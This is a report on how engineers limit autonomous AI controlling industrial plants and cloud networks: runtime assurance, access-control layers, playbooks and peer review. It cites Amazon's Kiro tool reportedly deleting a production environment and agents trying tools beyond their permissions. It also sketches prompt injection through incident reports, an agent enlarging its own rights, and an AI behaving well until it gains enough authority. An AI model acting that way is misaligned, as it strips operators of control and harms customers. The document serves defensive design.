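Staff at a solar farm can approve each repair session because sessions are rare, but a cooling system or a distillation column may need new settings every few minutes, day and night. Having a person approve every change would save little work over having that person make the changes. Google and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, have therefore let AI change the settings directly, within limits that engineers fix in advance and other equipment enforces. Both companies report large savings and safe operation. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies or their customers, but the theory behind such designs is public and shows fairly precisely when the limits hold and when they fail.

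### Google's cooling system in 2018

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that only recommended cooling settings. Operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more cooling equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much of their time. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

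Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. From billions of possible actions, the program dropped those with highly uncertain predictions, and it checked its choice against constraints the operators had written. It then sent the acceptable action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out.

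If the AI broke a constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, and the cooling then followed the site's ordinary rules. Google made these handovers gradual to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

An intruder who took over the cloud program could probably have bypassed the confidence estimate and the operators' list, because both were in the cloud with the AI. The local check, the ordinary rules and the operators' override would still have worked. But if both lists of constraints were based on the same mistake about what the equipment could withstand, a dangerous action would have passed both checks, as the faulty file passed CrowdStrike's validator.

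Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency improved by 12% when the AI first took direct control, and that the improvement had reached about 30% nine months later. They attribute the increase to the growing amount of training data. They compared the results with past performance, not with similar data centres under ordinary control in the same months, so other causes could account for part of the gain.

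The saving also applies only to cooling. If a data centre uses 8 units of electricity on cooling and 2 on other overheads for every 100 it uses on computing, a 30% cut in cooling saves 2.4 units, or about 2% of the total. That is a lot of money for a company of Google's size, but an overheated data centre could easily cost more. Google kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability.

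Google and DeepMind later tried AI control at two commercial sites with Trane, a building equipment maker, and in 2022 they reported savings of about 9% and 13%. It is less clear what Google's own data centres use now. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the cooling AI in the present tense and credits it with a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% improvement in power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computers. The PUE figure can't be literally true, because Google's PUE is roughly 1.1 and a 15% improvement would bring it below 1, meaning that the computers used more electricity than the whole site. The figure probably refers to the overhead above 1. Because of this error, the article is weak evidence that the 2018 system is still running in the same form.

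### Two valves at a chemical plant

Yokogawa's best-documented installation is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant, which used to belong to the chemical company JSR. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay close to a target level or product quality falls, and the plant saves steam by using as much waste heat as possible.

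Conventional automatic control could not manage both, partly because rain and snow changed the temperature suddenly. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article.

The AI that replaced them uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so the program learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then compared the program's behaviour with past operating data, including how it would have handled earlier problems, and later with live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators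 reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system themselves.

The AI then controlled the two valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

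The AI resumed work after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of operation, through temperature changes of about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control had. By Sakura's 2026 talk, it had been running for more than four years, and the plant had attributed no problems to it.

Four years without a failure is a good record, but a system that fails at random once every 16 months on average would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it. That risk would be tolerable if a failure only wasted steam, but not if it could damage the column, so the plant's safety has to depend mainly on the limits around the AI.

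Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the AI copes with changes to the plant. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the trial. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the evidence that the AI tolerates modifications is weaker than the announcement suggests.

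### What the AI could and could not change

The AI at Yokkaichi could set the positions of two valves. Rule-based limits restricted the values it could choose, and staff say it keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level. It sent its commands to Yokogawa's CENTUM VP control system, which kept its existing alarms and interlocks. Interlocks block an action unless set conditions hold. Emergency shutoff devices and fire protection worked alongside CENTUM VP and, like the safety controllers at the Saudi plant, could act regardless of what the ordinary controls were doing. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal control, and the plant had a plan for responding if the AI system broke down.

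Yokogawa doesn't say in any of its accounts whether CENTUM VP would have blocked a command from the AI's computer to a third valve. This matters little for the AI itself, which only calculates positions for two valves and, unlike an AI agent, can't write a program or look for another way in. But an intruder on the same computer could do both, so the control system needs to accept only commands for those two valves from that computer, instead of relying on the AI to send no others.

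AI can also work with less authority than this. Yokogawa describes one arrangement in which the AI suggests target values to the operators, and another in which the AI enters the targets itself while a conventional controller moves the valves. The second keeps a well-understood controller between the AI and the equipment, so it seems better than direct AI control wherever conventional control works. ENEOS gave the AI direct control because conventional control had failed on this column. Sakura said the company deliberately kept conventional control everywhere else.

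The largest installation so far is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several reinforcement-learning agents of the same type now control acid gas removal there. In this process, a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Yokogawa again trained the AI on a simulator and introduced it in three phases, one part of the process at a time.

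Initial results showed 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use, and much less manual intervention. These are the company's own figures, from before it finished its detailed evaluation. The announcement mentions the "safety functions of the existing plant" but does not list the valves or settings the AI can change, or the limits on them. Those details matter more at Fadhili than at Yokkaichi because hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous and several agents acting together can produce combinations of settings that no single agent would.

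The AI at these plants is not a language model. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa said that users can add generative AI to get recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control", in which software adjusts the plant without a person in between.

AI is also becoming a standard part of the control system. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM, on sale since 19 November 2026, that supports AI control and has built-in AI functions. This will probably make such projects cheaper. It also puts AI functions in the same product as many of the interlocks meant to limit them, so a buyer should ask how the two are separated.

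### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance is a general method for using a controller that engineers cannot fully verify, by checking its commands while the plant is running. The simplest version is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple safety controller that engineers have verified, a monitor that detects danger, and a switch that selects which controller's command reaches the plant. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the safety controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

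The monitor has to act before a limit is broken, so the method uses two sets of states:

- The safe set contains every state in which the plant is within its limits at that moment.
- The recoverable set contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on, despite any disturbance that the engineers have allowed for.

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a wall five metres away is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set because no brakes could stop it in time.

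The rule is to accept the complex controller's action only if every possible next state is recoverable, and otherwise to let the simple controller act. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a version of this rule as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in C; otherwise u_act = u_b

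Here x is the plant's present state, u_des is the complex controller's command, u_b is the simple controller's command, and u_act is the command sent to the plant. The term φ(x, u_des) is the predicted state after one time step, and C has to be the recoverable set for the guarantee to last beyond that step. The equation tests only one predicted state. If the plant might end up in several states, for example because the inflow varies, the monitor has to test all of them.

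Suppose the plant starts in a recoverable state. The monitor accepts the complex controller's action only if the next state is also recoverable. If the monitor rejects the action, the simple controller takes over from the current recoverable state, and by definition it can keep the plant safe from there. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the plant never leaves the safe set.

This proof holds even if the complex controller is a broken neural network or one that an intruder has installed, as long as it cannot alter the monitor, the switch or the simple controller. This makes Simplex unusually attractive for AI, because nobody has to predict what the AI will do.

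Other runtime assurance methods include filters that adjust the complex controller's command just enough to keep it safe, so the AI loses less of its performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the main methods and finds that these filters can make the command chatter, or flip rapidly back and forth, and must solve an optimisation problem while the plant runs. Blending the two controllers' commands makes verification hard, and calculating all reachable states as the plant runs takes a lot of computing. The paper favours Simplex where computing power is limited and timing matters, as is the case for much of the equipment in a waterworks.

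Google's and Yokogawa's designs have most of the same parts: an unverified AI, a separate check and a conventional controller to fall back on. But neither company has published a calculation of its recoverable set, and fixed limits on each setting can't replace one. Suppose a cooling system's limits allow the AI to switch off two of five chillers and to let the water warm to 18°C. Either action may be harmless alone. But if the AI does both on a hot afternoon and a chiller takes ten minutes to restart, the servers could overheat before the conventional controller can cool them, even though every command was within its limit.

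### A tank that must not overfill

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a tank, and the tank must never hold more than 90 units of water. Water flows in at up to 4 units a minute and none flows out. The valve takes 3 minutes to close, and the monitor checks the level once a minute. The simple controller only closes the valve.

With the valve fully open, every level up to 90 is safe, but only levels up to 78 are recoverable, because up to 12 more units can enter during the 3 minutes of closing. The monitor also has to allow for the minute before its next check, in which the AI could let in another 4. So closing must start by

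90 − 4 × (3 + 1) = 74

| Reading at a check | Highest level at the next check | Highest level if the valve starts closing then | Who gets control now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 74 | 86 | The AI |
| 74 | 78 | 90 | The AI, for the last time |
| 75 | 79 | 91 | The simple controller |

The calculation deliberately overestimates the inflow by assuming that water enters at full speed until the valve is completely shut, whereas a real valve lets in less as it closes. As a result, the AI can't use the top 16 units of the tank, or about 18% of its capacity. A valve that closed in 1 minute would raise the threshold from 74 to 82, while checking every 15 seconds would raise it only to 77, so a faster valve is a better investment here than a faster monitor. With checks every five minutes, the interval at which Google's AI chose its actions, the threshold would fall to 58.

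A real tank also empties, so the level would soon drop back below 74 after the simple controller closed the valve. Control might then pass between the two controllers every few minutes. Engineers can prevent this by returning control to the AI only at a clearly lower level, such as 60.

Closing the valve is also not enough when water flows out of the tank, because a tank that supplies a hospital must not run dry. The simple controller has to keep the level between two limits for as long as the AI is out of action, so it must be able to run the tank by itself, even if less efficiently. A data centre can't turn its cooling off to be safe either, which is why Google kept the old rules ready to take over. The AI must also not disable equipment the simple controller needs, for instance by switching off the standby pumps, so the recoverable set has to account for the state of that equipment as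 well as the water level.

### Wrong figures and false readings

The guarantee depends on accurate numerical assumptions. The table shows how high the water could get if the monitor leaves the AI in control at a reading of 74 and one of those assumptions is wrong.

| What is wrong | Highest possible level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| The inflow can reach 6 units a minute | 98 |
| The valve has aged and takes 5 minutes to close | 98 |
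| The sensor reads 10 units too low | 100 |
| The sensor always shows 74 | No limit until the tank overflows |

Maintenance is one of the most likely causes of such errors. Replacing a worn pump with a more powerful one, for example, may raise the inflow from 4 to 6 units a minute. The threshold should then drop to 66, but the monitor will keep using 74 until somebody changes it. Any repair that alters the plant therefore has to include recalculating the limits. The repair system should not have permission to enter the new figure.

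False readings are a more serious problem when an intruder is responsible. A monitor can catch a crude falsification by comparing measurements. For example, if the flow meter shows 4 units a minute entering the tank and none leaving, a level reading that stays at 74 can't be right. But an intruder who controls both instruments can make their readings agree, and the monitor will then apply its rule correctly to readings that don't match the real tank.

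A float switch wired directly to the valve would help, because it doesn't depend on either instrument or on any software. If it starts closing the valve at 78, the water stops at 90 or below. The switch would not interfere with ordinary operation, because the monitor should act before the water reaches 78. It would not protect against the bigger pump, which at 6 units a minute could add up to 18 units while the valve closed and raise the level to 96. A length of pipe too narrow to carry more than 4 units a minute would prevent that.

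### Harm within the limits

An AI can also do damage without breaking a limit. The tank's monitor checks only whether the tank might overfill, so it would not stop an AI from keeping the tank nearly empty before the morning peak, or from opening and closing the valve far more often than necessary. If the valve lasts 100,000 movements, moving it every 15 minutes would wear it out in just under three years, but moving it every 4 minutes would do so in nine months.

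An AI need not be hostile to behave this way. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, says the key to reinforcement learning is the design of the reward function, the formula that calculates the score. A formula that gave slightly too much weight to saving steam might teach an AI to let the product's purity drift towards the minimum that customers accept. An AI with bad goals of its own could do the same deliberately and more patiently.

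Engineers can add limits for the harms they think of, such as a minimum level before the morning peak or a maximum number of valve movements a day. Each added limit covers one more harm but leaves the AI slightly less freedom to improve the process. Lists of permitted actions can still allow harms that nobody thought of, because they restrict the system's actions but not its objective.

Operators are not a dependable backup, because strange behaviour by the AI can also produce good results. One of Google's operators was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which saved energy. The valve movements that worried the operators at Yokkaichi turned out to be fine. Operators who have seen several such surprises end well may stop questioning them, which makes them less likely to notice one that is slowly causing damage.

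Measuring results is more promising than judging individual actions. A plant could return to conventional control for one week in ten and compare purity, energy use and wear under the two systems. If the AI normally saves 40% of the steam, the average saving would fall to 36%, and the operators would have some extra work. The comparison would reveal a steady loss of quality or a valve that wears too fast, provided the plant measures both. It would miss a rare harmful action timed for the worst moment, so the plant would still depend on its hard limits to guard against that.

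A good record also creates pressure to relax those limits. Gamble and Gao expected Google to widen the AI's range of settings as the technology matured, for larger savings. But the AI's record within the narrow range is only weak evidence of how it would behave outside it. Staff at Yokkaichi would like to use the same AI for polymerisation, the next stage of production, which turns butadiene into rubber, but they expect this to be difficult. Polymerisation gives off heat, and heat speeds up the reaction, so closing a valve may not be enough to stop it. Engineers would have to work out from scratch which states are recoverable, and the AI's four good years on the distillation column would not help them much.

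## AI agents that repair cloud services: Microsoft and Amazon

An AI agent that repairs a cloud network reads incident reports, chooses among dozens of software tools and works out its own sequence of commands. Nobody can list in advance everything it might try, whereas the AI that runs the distillation column at Yokkaichi can only calculate positions for two valves. In July 2026 Microsoft engineers described how they limit such agents on a network spanning hundreds of data centres. The agents diagnose faults but may not change network equipment themselves. At Amazon in December 2025, an AI coding tool with an engineer's permissions reportedly deleted a working system, and a service in one Chinese region failed for 13 hours.

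### One request through five layers

In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) require every request from an AI agent to pass five checks, any of which can block it, because agents differ from ordinary automation. Engineers can read a script and test it thoroughly, but an agent built on a language model may respond differently to identical inputs. An attacker can also redirect the agent by hiding instructions in an incident report, which is called prompt injection.

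Suppose a router in the data centre dc2 is losing data, and an agent wants to read the state of its connections.

| Layer | Why this request passes | A similar request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The agent belongs to an approved group | One from an agent nobody has enrolled |
| Tool | It may use the network map | Using the service that relays commands to devices |
| Function | It may read from the map | Changing a router's configuration |
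| Parameter | dc2 is one of its three data centres | Reading a router in dc9 |
| Context | An incident is open and it has read four devices | Reading an eleventh device |

The checks take about three thousandths of a second on average. The agent's model is given only the tools on its own list, but Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to use others because the model had hallucinated abilities it did not have. They also found that limiting an agent's functions was not enough, because an agent allowed to query any device could map the entire network.

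The parameter layer compares text with a pattern, so it depends on how people name things. One example in the paper blocks every environment whose name starts with "prod-", for production, but it would not block a production system named "live-east". Another example lists the three data centres that a role may reach, so the role cannot reach anything new or oddly named until somebody adds it to the list. The second kind of pattern is much safer for a repair system, though it will block more legitimate work.

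The team that owns each tool writes its rules in a shared file, and a reviewer has to approve every change. Giving teams this responsibility cut the median time for a rule change from 5.3 days to 0.8. A new rule takes effect within 30 seconds of approval, which makes these files an attractive target. The paper describes agents as read-only, but its access table applies that restriction only to the core platform and network devices. Agents may write to office and software-development systems, subject to each tool's rules, and a store of rule files would normally be one of those systems. If so, an agent could propose a rule that expands its own authority, and a busy reviewer might approve it. Agents therefore need an explicit ban on editing these files.

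### The intersection of three sets of rights

Each request also carries what Malik and colleagues call a compound identity, which combines the identity of the person the agent is working for, the agent's own identity, and the present context, such as the incident that started the work. The agent may do only what all three allow:

allowed actions = H ∩ A ∩ C

H is the set of actions the human may take, A is the set the agent may take, and C is the set of actions that fit the context. The symbol ∩ means the actions the sets have in common.

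For example, an engineer may read, restart or delete any of 100 systems, which makes 300 possible actions. The agent's own rights cover only reading and restarting, and the open incident concerns one system. The intersection therefore contains two actions, reading that system and restarting it. An agent that borrowed the engineer's rights could take all 300.

The intersection of the agent's rights and the engineer's also limits the damage from some configuration mistakes. If an administrator accidentally gives the engineer access to 500 systems, the agent can still take only those two actions. This protection disappears if someone sets up the agent's rights by copying the engineer's.

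This works only while the person is logged in, and the paper acknowledges that this causes trouble when a fault occurs at night. Waiting for the on-call engineer to log in is probably acceptable for most faults, but not for one that spreads within seconds. Leaving a session open all night would avoid the wait, but the agent would then be acting in the name of somebody who is asleep.

### Agents diagnose, playbooks make the changes

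An agent that finds a fault requests a playbook, a repair procedure that engineers have written, reviewed and tested in advance. A playbook runs the same steps every time. Microsoft allows playbooks to make changes that agents cannot make directly, but playbooks must still reach network devices through an intermediary service. Only people may connect to a device directly, and only in an emergency.

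The riskiest changes to production systems need approval from several people for each operation, and agents may not request that approval. Malik and colleagues argue that a system with unpredictable behaviour should never be able to authorise its own high-risk work, however good its record. The ban also prevents a faulty agent from sending approvers repeated requests until somebody says yes. An engineer can still request approval on an agent's advice, and the protection then depends on how carefully the engineer checks that advice.

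An agent that selects a playbook and fills in its parameters still has indirect write authority. Suppose two routers back each other up and one of them fails. The agent asks for the restart playbook but names the healthy router. Every step of the playbook runs as tested, and customers lose their connection because the only working router is restarting. With 60 playbooks and 1,000 devices, agents could have up to 60,000 combinations to choose from, and engineers' tests of the playbooks don't cover those choices.

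Choosing among playbooks still gives an agent far less authority than writing its own commands. The agent can't erase a router's memory unless one of the playbooks does that. Its authority shrinks further if the playbook checks the fault independently of the agent. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), a companion paper on the repair agents, describes playbooks with explicit preconditions and a check that enough backup equipment is running before any repair. A restart playbook that reads the router's condition directly can avoid restarting a healthy router, even if the agent made a mistake or an intruder planted a false incident report. A precondition that relies on the agent's description of the fault doesn't give this protection.

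Playbooks also run under their own identity. Malik and colleagues don't explain whether the human's permissions still apply once a playbook has started. If those permissions no longer apply, an engineer who is only allowed to read a router's settings could have an agent restart the router through a playbook. The launcher should check the same intersection of permissions again before it runs the playbook.

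In Malik's design, software monitors how engineers resolve incidents, turns the common steps into a playbook and tests it against past incidents. The system then keeps updating the playbook using human feedback and the results of agents' repairs. At the highest of five levels of autonomy, an agent can refine its own procedures. It then controls the steps in a playbook as well as the choice of playbook, so the agent and the playbook remain separate only if somebody else reviews every revision as strictly as the original.

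### Eight months without an unauthorised write

Malik and colleagues report these results from eight months of use:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Specialised agents | More than 20 |
| Playbooks | More than 60 |
| Playbook executions | 1,474 |
| Detected attempts to exceed privileges | 47, all blocked |
| Unauthorised writes | None |
| Legitimate operations refused | 0.3% |
| Agent operations per day | 450 |

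At 450 operations a day, the agents would have performed about 110,000 in eight months. A refusal rate of 0.3% would mean the system refused roughly 330 legitimate requests, or about seven for each attempt it blocked. That seems a small drawback, since a person can take over a job that an agent is not allowed to do.

The absence of unauthorised writes does not show that every repair was correct, because a write counts as unauthorised only if it breaks the rules. A playbook that restarts the wrong router with valid permission would not be counted. In the companion paper, Malik reports that agents made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, none of them visible to customers. If the same rate applied to the 1,474 playbook executions, up to about 70 of them could have been unnecessary.

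The number of attempts that the system failed to detect is also unknown. If it missed one in ten, it missed about five in addition to the 47 it caught. The paper doesn't report how many of the 47 were confused requests and how many came from somebody trying to misuse an agent. An agent that asks for a tool that doesn't exist is much easier to stop than an opponent who is looking for a gap in the rules.

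Microsoft's engineers reported on a system they had designed and measured themselves. They had no similar network with simpler controls for comparison, so the figures cannot show how much each layer contributes. An outside team trying to get past the layers would provide better evidence than another eight months without an incident.

The paper is also inconsistent about scale. Its abstract refers to "thousands of operations daily", while a table gives 450 agent operations a day. Playbooks might account for the difference, but 1,474 playbook executions in eight months is about six a day, so each would have to perform more than 250 operations to bring the daily total to 2,000. The executions may have been counted over a shorter period, whose length the paper doesn't give. The inconsistency doesn't affect the logic of the design, but Microsoft may have less experience with the design than the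 abstract suggests.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed in one region of mainland China in mid-December 2025, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make some changes without their intervention. Kiro decided that the best solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

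The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers had not needed approval from a second person, which AWS normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role (a named set of permissions) had been set up wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, the interruption affected no other services, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

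Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless the user changes that setting. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production system.

The two accounts disagree about blame but are largely compatible on the facts. Amazon says that the role was too broad, and the newspaper's sources say that the AI tool could use all of its permissions. Either a narrower role or a separate set of rights for Kiro might have prevented the deletion. Under Microsoft's rule, a mistake in the engineer's role would not have been enough to let an agent delete the system, because the agent's own rights and the context would also have had to allow it.

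### Permissions inherited from people

A person with the same role could have deleted the system, as Amazon says, but would probably have hesitated to delete a working service to fix a smaller fault. In guidance published in April 2026, AWS itself explains that developers often have broad permissions because human judgment serves as a safeguard, and that an agent using those permissions acts "without that judgment at machine speed". This makes it hard to accept Amazon's statement to the press that AI tools were involved only by coincidence.

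The guidance tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to consider how much damage that could cause. It recommends dedicated roles for agents, with a limit on permissions that developers cannot exceed. Customer-built software can also request a temporary login for each task, restricted to the permissions that the role and the task have in common. This is similar to Microsoft's intersection, but the customer has to set it up.

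Separate rights are useful only if the cloud can tell an agent from its user. In March 2026 AWS introduced markers that allow different rules for the two. They work automatically when the agent connects through AWS's own servers for AI tools, but an agent on a developer's computer can also run ordinary commands that bypass those servers. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to label such activity in AWS's logs, using the identifying details that coding agents leave when they start other programs. The method assumes that agents generally don't try to hide. That assumption is reasonable for finding out which agent made a mistake, but a hostile agent could remove the details and appear to be the developer.

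In December 2026, AWS announced a more thorough remedy, a preview of individual identities for agents and other programs. Each identity's login lasts at most 1 hour or 12 hours, depending on its type, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*. A stolen login is therefore useful for less time, but an agent making one change a second could still make 3,600 changes before a one-hour login expired. An identity alone also doesn't limit what an agent can do. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) notes that an agent with a broad role can still do everything the role allows.

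At least one Amazon team now gives its agent much less authority. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent can read the team's cloud accounts but not change them, and an engineer decides what to do about the fault. After one alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes.

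Reads make up 96.9% of that agent's tool calls. An agent can evidently do much of the diagnosis without permission to change anything. The percentage is less useful for estimating how long repairs take, because one restart after 30 reads may be the only step that restores the service.

### What peer review can catch

After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. A second person might well have stopped Kiro, because a plan to delete a live system is easy to recognise as dangerous. But Amazon has not said publicly whether the reviewer approves each change or only the engineer's access. If the reviewer approves only the access, the agent can still delete the system afterwards.

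AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* warns that reviewers who see too many requests start approving them by reflex, a problem it calls "consent fatigue". It treats human review as a secondary control behind automatic checks. In a survey reported by TechTarget, 96% of developers did not trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The company behind the survey sells a code-checking tool.

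If an agent proposes 50 changes a day and one in 1,000 would destroy something important, it proposes about 18 dangerous changes a year. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets about two through, while a tired one who catches half lets about nine through. Removing the agent's permission to delete production systems prevents all such deletions however tired the reviewer is, but not other kinds of damage.

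Peer review therefore works better as an addition to narrower permissions than as a substitute for them. If the agent can handle most changes on its own within strict limits, the reviewer may see one request a day instead of 50 and have time to examine it properly. The reviewer should check the command itself and the system it will affect, because the agent's summary could describe a deletion as routine cleaning, by mistake or on purpose.

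AWS offers a different way to reduce the number of approvals. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight, a service in preview since 1 December. Customers define what their agents must not do, and the service converts this into fixed rules. It then uses automated reasoning, a method of mathematical proof, to verify that the agents cannot break them. This could be much stronger than testing, since a proof covers cases that nobody thought to test. But the proof shows only that agents follow the rules as written. A rule against deleting production systems doesn't protect a system that somebody forgot to label as production, and wrong labels contributed to Google's outage in 2019.

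### Permissions that shrink when the evidence weakens

An agent's permissions usually stay the same until somebody edits them, even if the reasons for granting them no longer apply. Suppose engineers test a repair agent on routers running firmware version 5, then allow the agent to restart those routers without approval. After the routers are upgraded to version 6, the test results are still accurate for version 5 but provide little evidence of how the agent will handle the new firmware.

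*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes linking permissions to such evidence. Evidence supports a permission only if it is valid and applies to current conditions. When it stops applying, the agent's authority shrinks automatically, for example from restarting routers to recommending restarts. New tests can restore the authority, but never beyond a ceiling set by the person or organisation responsible for the agent.

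The proposal also deals with approvals that go out of date. Each approval carries the current version number, which increases whenever the agent's authority changes. In Shajari's example, an AI places a trade under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. The AI's trading limit then falls, and the version becomes 42. The system that would carry out the trade compares the two numbers and rejects the order. A similar check when records were being written would have prevented Amazon's outage of October 2025, in which a slow program replaced new records with old ones.

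Malik's design for Microsoft's network already includes a simpler way to reduce an agent's authority. If too many repairs of one kind fail within a set time, the agent drops to a lower level of autonomy for that kind of repair. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

The two approaches respond at different times. Suppose the new firmware makes every restart go wrong, and the rule lowers the agent's autonomy once more than two of its last 20 repairs have failed. An agent with no earlier failures would damage three routers before losing its authority. Under Shajari's method, it would lose that authority when the firmware changed, before damaging any routers, provided somebody had recorded that the tests depended on the firmware version. Such records are likely to have gaps, so counting failures as well makes sense.

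A good record is also weak protection against deliberate misbehavior, because an AI could work flawlessly until it had enough authority to do serious damage. Malik's highest level, at which an agent may refine its own procedures, is therefore a risky reward for a good record. A fixed ceiling on authority limits what such an AI can gain by waiting.

Shajari tested the method only in a simulated trading system, where the software withdrew authority, restored it and rejected outdated orders as intended. Trading is a favourable case because an AI whose evidence becomes doubtful can usually stop trading without much harm. A large network failure creates conditions that nobody has tested, so the method might withdraw the repair agent's authority just when operators most need repairs. Before adopting the method, an operator would need playbooks that still work in such conditions, or enough engineers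 on call to make the repairs themselves.

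## Fixed lists of permitted repairs: a network proposal and a water-tank experiment

Microsoft's agents choose among more than 60 playbooks, and the collection can grow. A stricter approach is to fix a short list of single actions and discard anything else the AI proposes. In March 2026 two engineers at Arrcus, an American network software company, proposed rules of this kind for AI that repairs routers and switches. Their proposal includes many other limits but has no published test results. In September researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, reported an experiment in which an AI defended two simulated water tanks by choosing among seven actions. That list was almost the only limit on the AI.

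### A draft for routers and switches

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) sets out thirteen principles for AI that changes network equipment without asking a person each time. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months, and this one lists two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026. No later version or successor seems to have appeared.

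Smith and Pai say their ideas come from running such systems on working networks. Their draft is therefore good evidence of what two practitioners consider prudent, but it contains no measurements, so it does not show how often the rules would prevent an outage.

### One fault, from alarm to rollback

Suppose a router normally receives 900 routes from a neighbouring router and suddenly receives only 40. An agent on the router compares this number with the normal level it has learned and raises an alarm. It sends a large language model a structured description of the fault, along with some history and a summary of the rules. The model runs elsewhere and cannot log in to the router. It returns a proposal in a fixed format, in this case to request the neighbour's routes again.

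The agent's checking software then allows the proposal only if the action is on the permitted list, the target is not protected, any numbers are within a safe range, and the agent has not used up its quota of repairs. If the software can't read the model's reply, it calls a person.

Next, the agent saves the connection's current state. If it can't, it leaves the connection alone. Otherwise, it makes the change to that connection only, takes fresh readings and runs the fault detection again. If the connection has not improved, or has got worse in any way, the agent restores the saved state and calls an operator. It may not try the same repair again unless a person allows it or the fault clears and later returns.

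This arrangement protects well against a confused or hostile model, because the model can only make suggestions. Smith and Pai acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the model by prompt injection, for instance through a port's description, but the checks apply to every suggestion regardless of why the model made it.

The checker gives much less protection against an intruder on the router. It is part of the agent, and the agent holds the login for the router's management interface, so whoever takes over the agent can skip the checks. Smith and Pai recommend checking at several layers, but they do not propose that the router itself reject commands that are not on the list. Many routers can restrict what a particular login may do, so the list could also be enforced on the router with little extra work.

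### The two lists and the prohibitions

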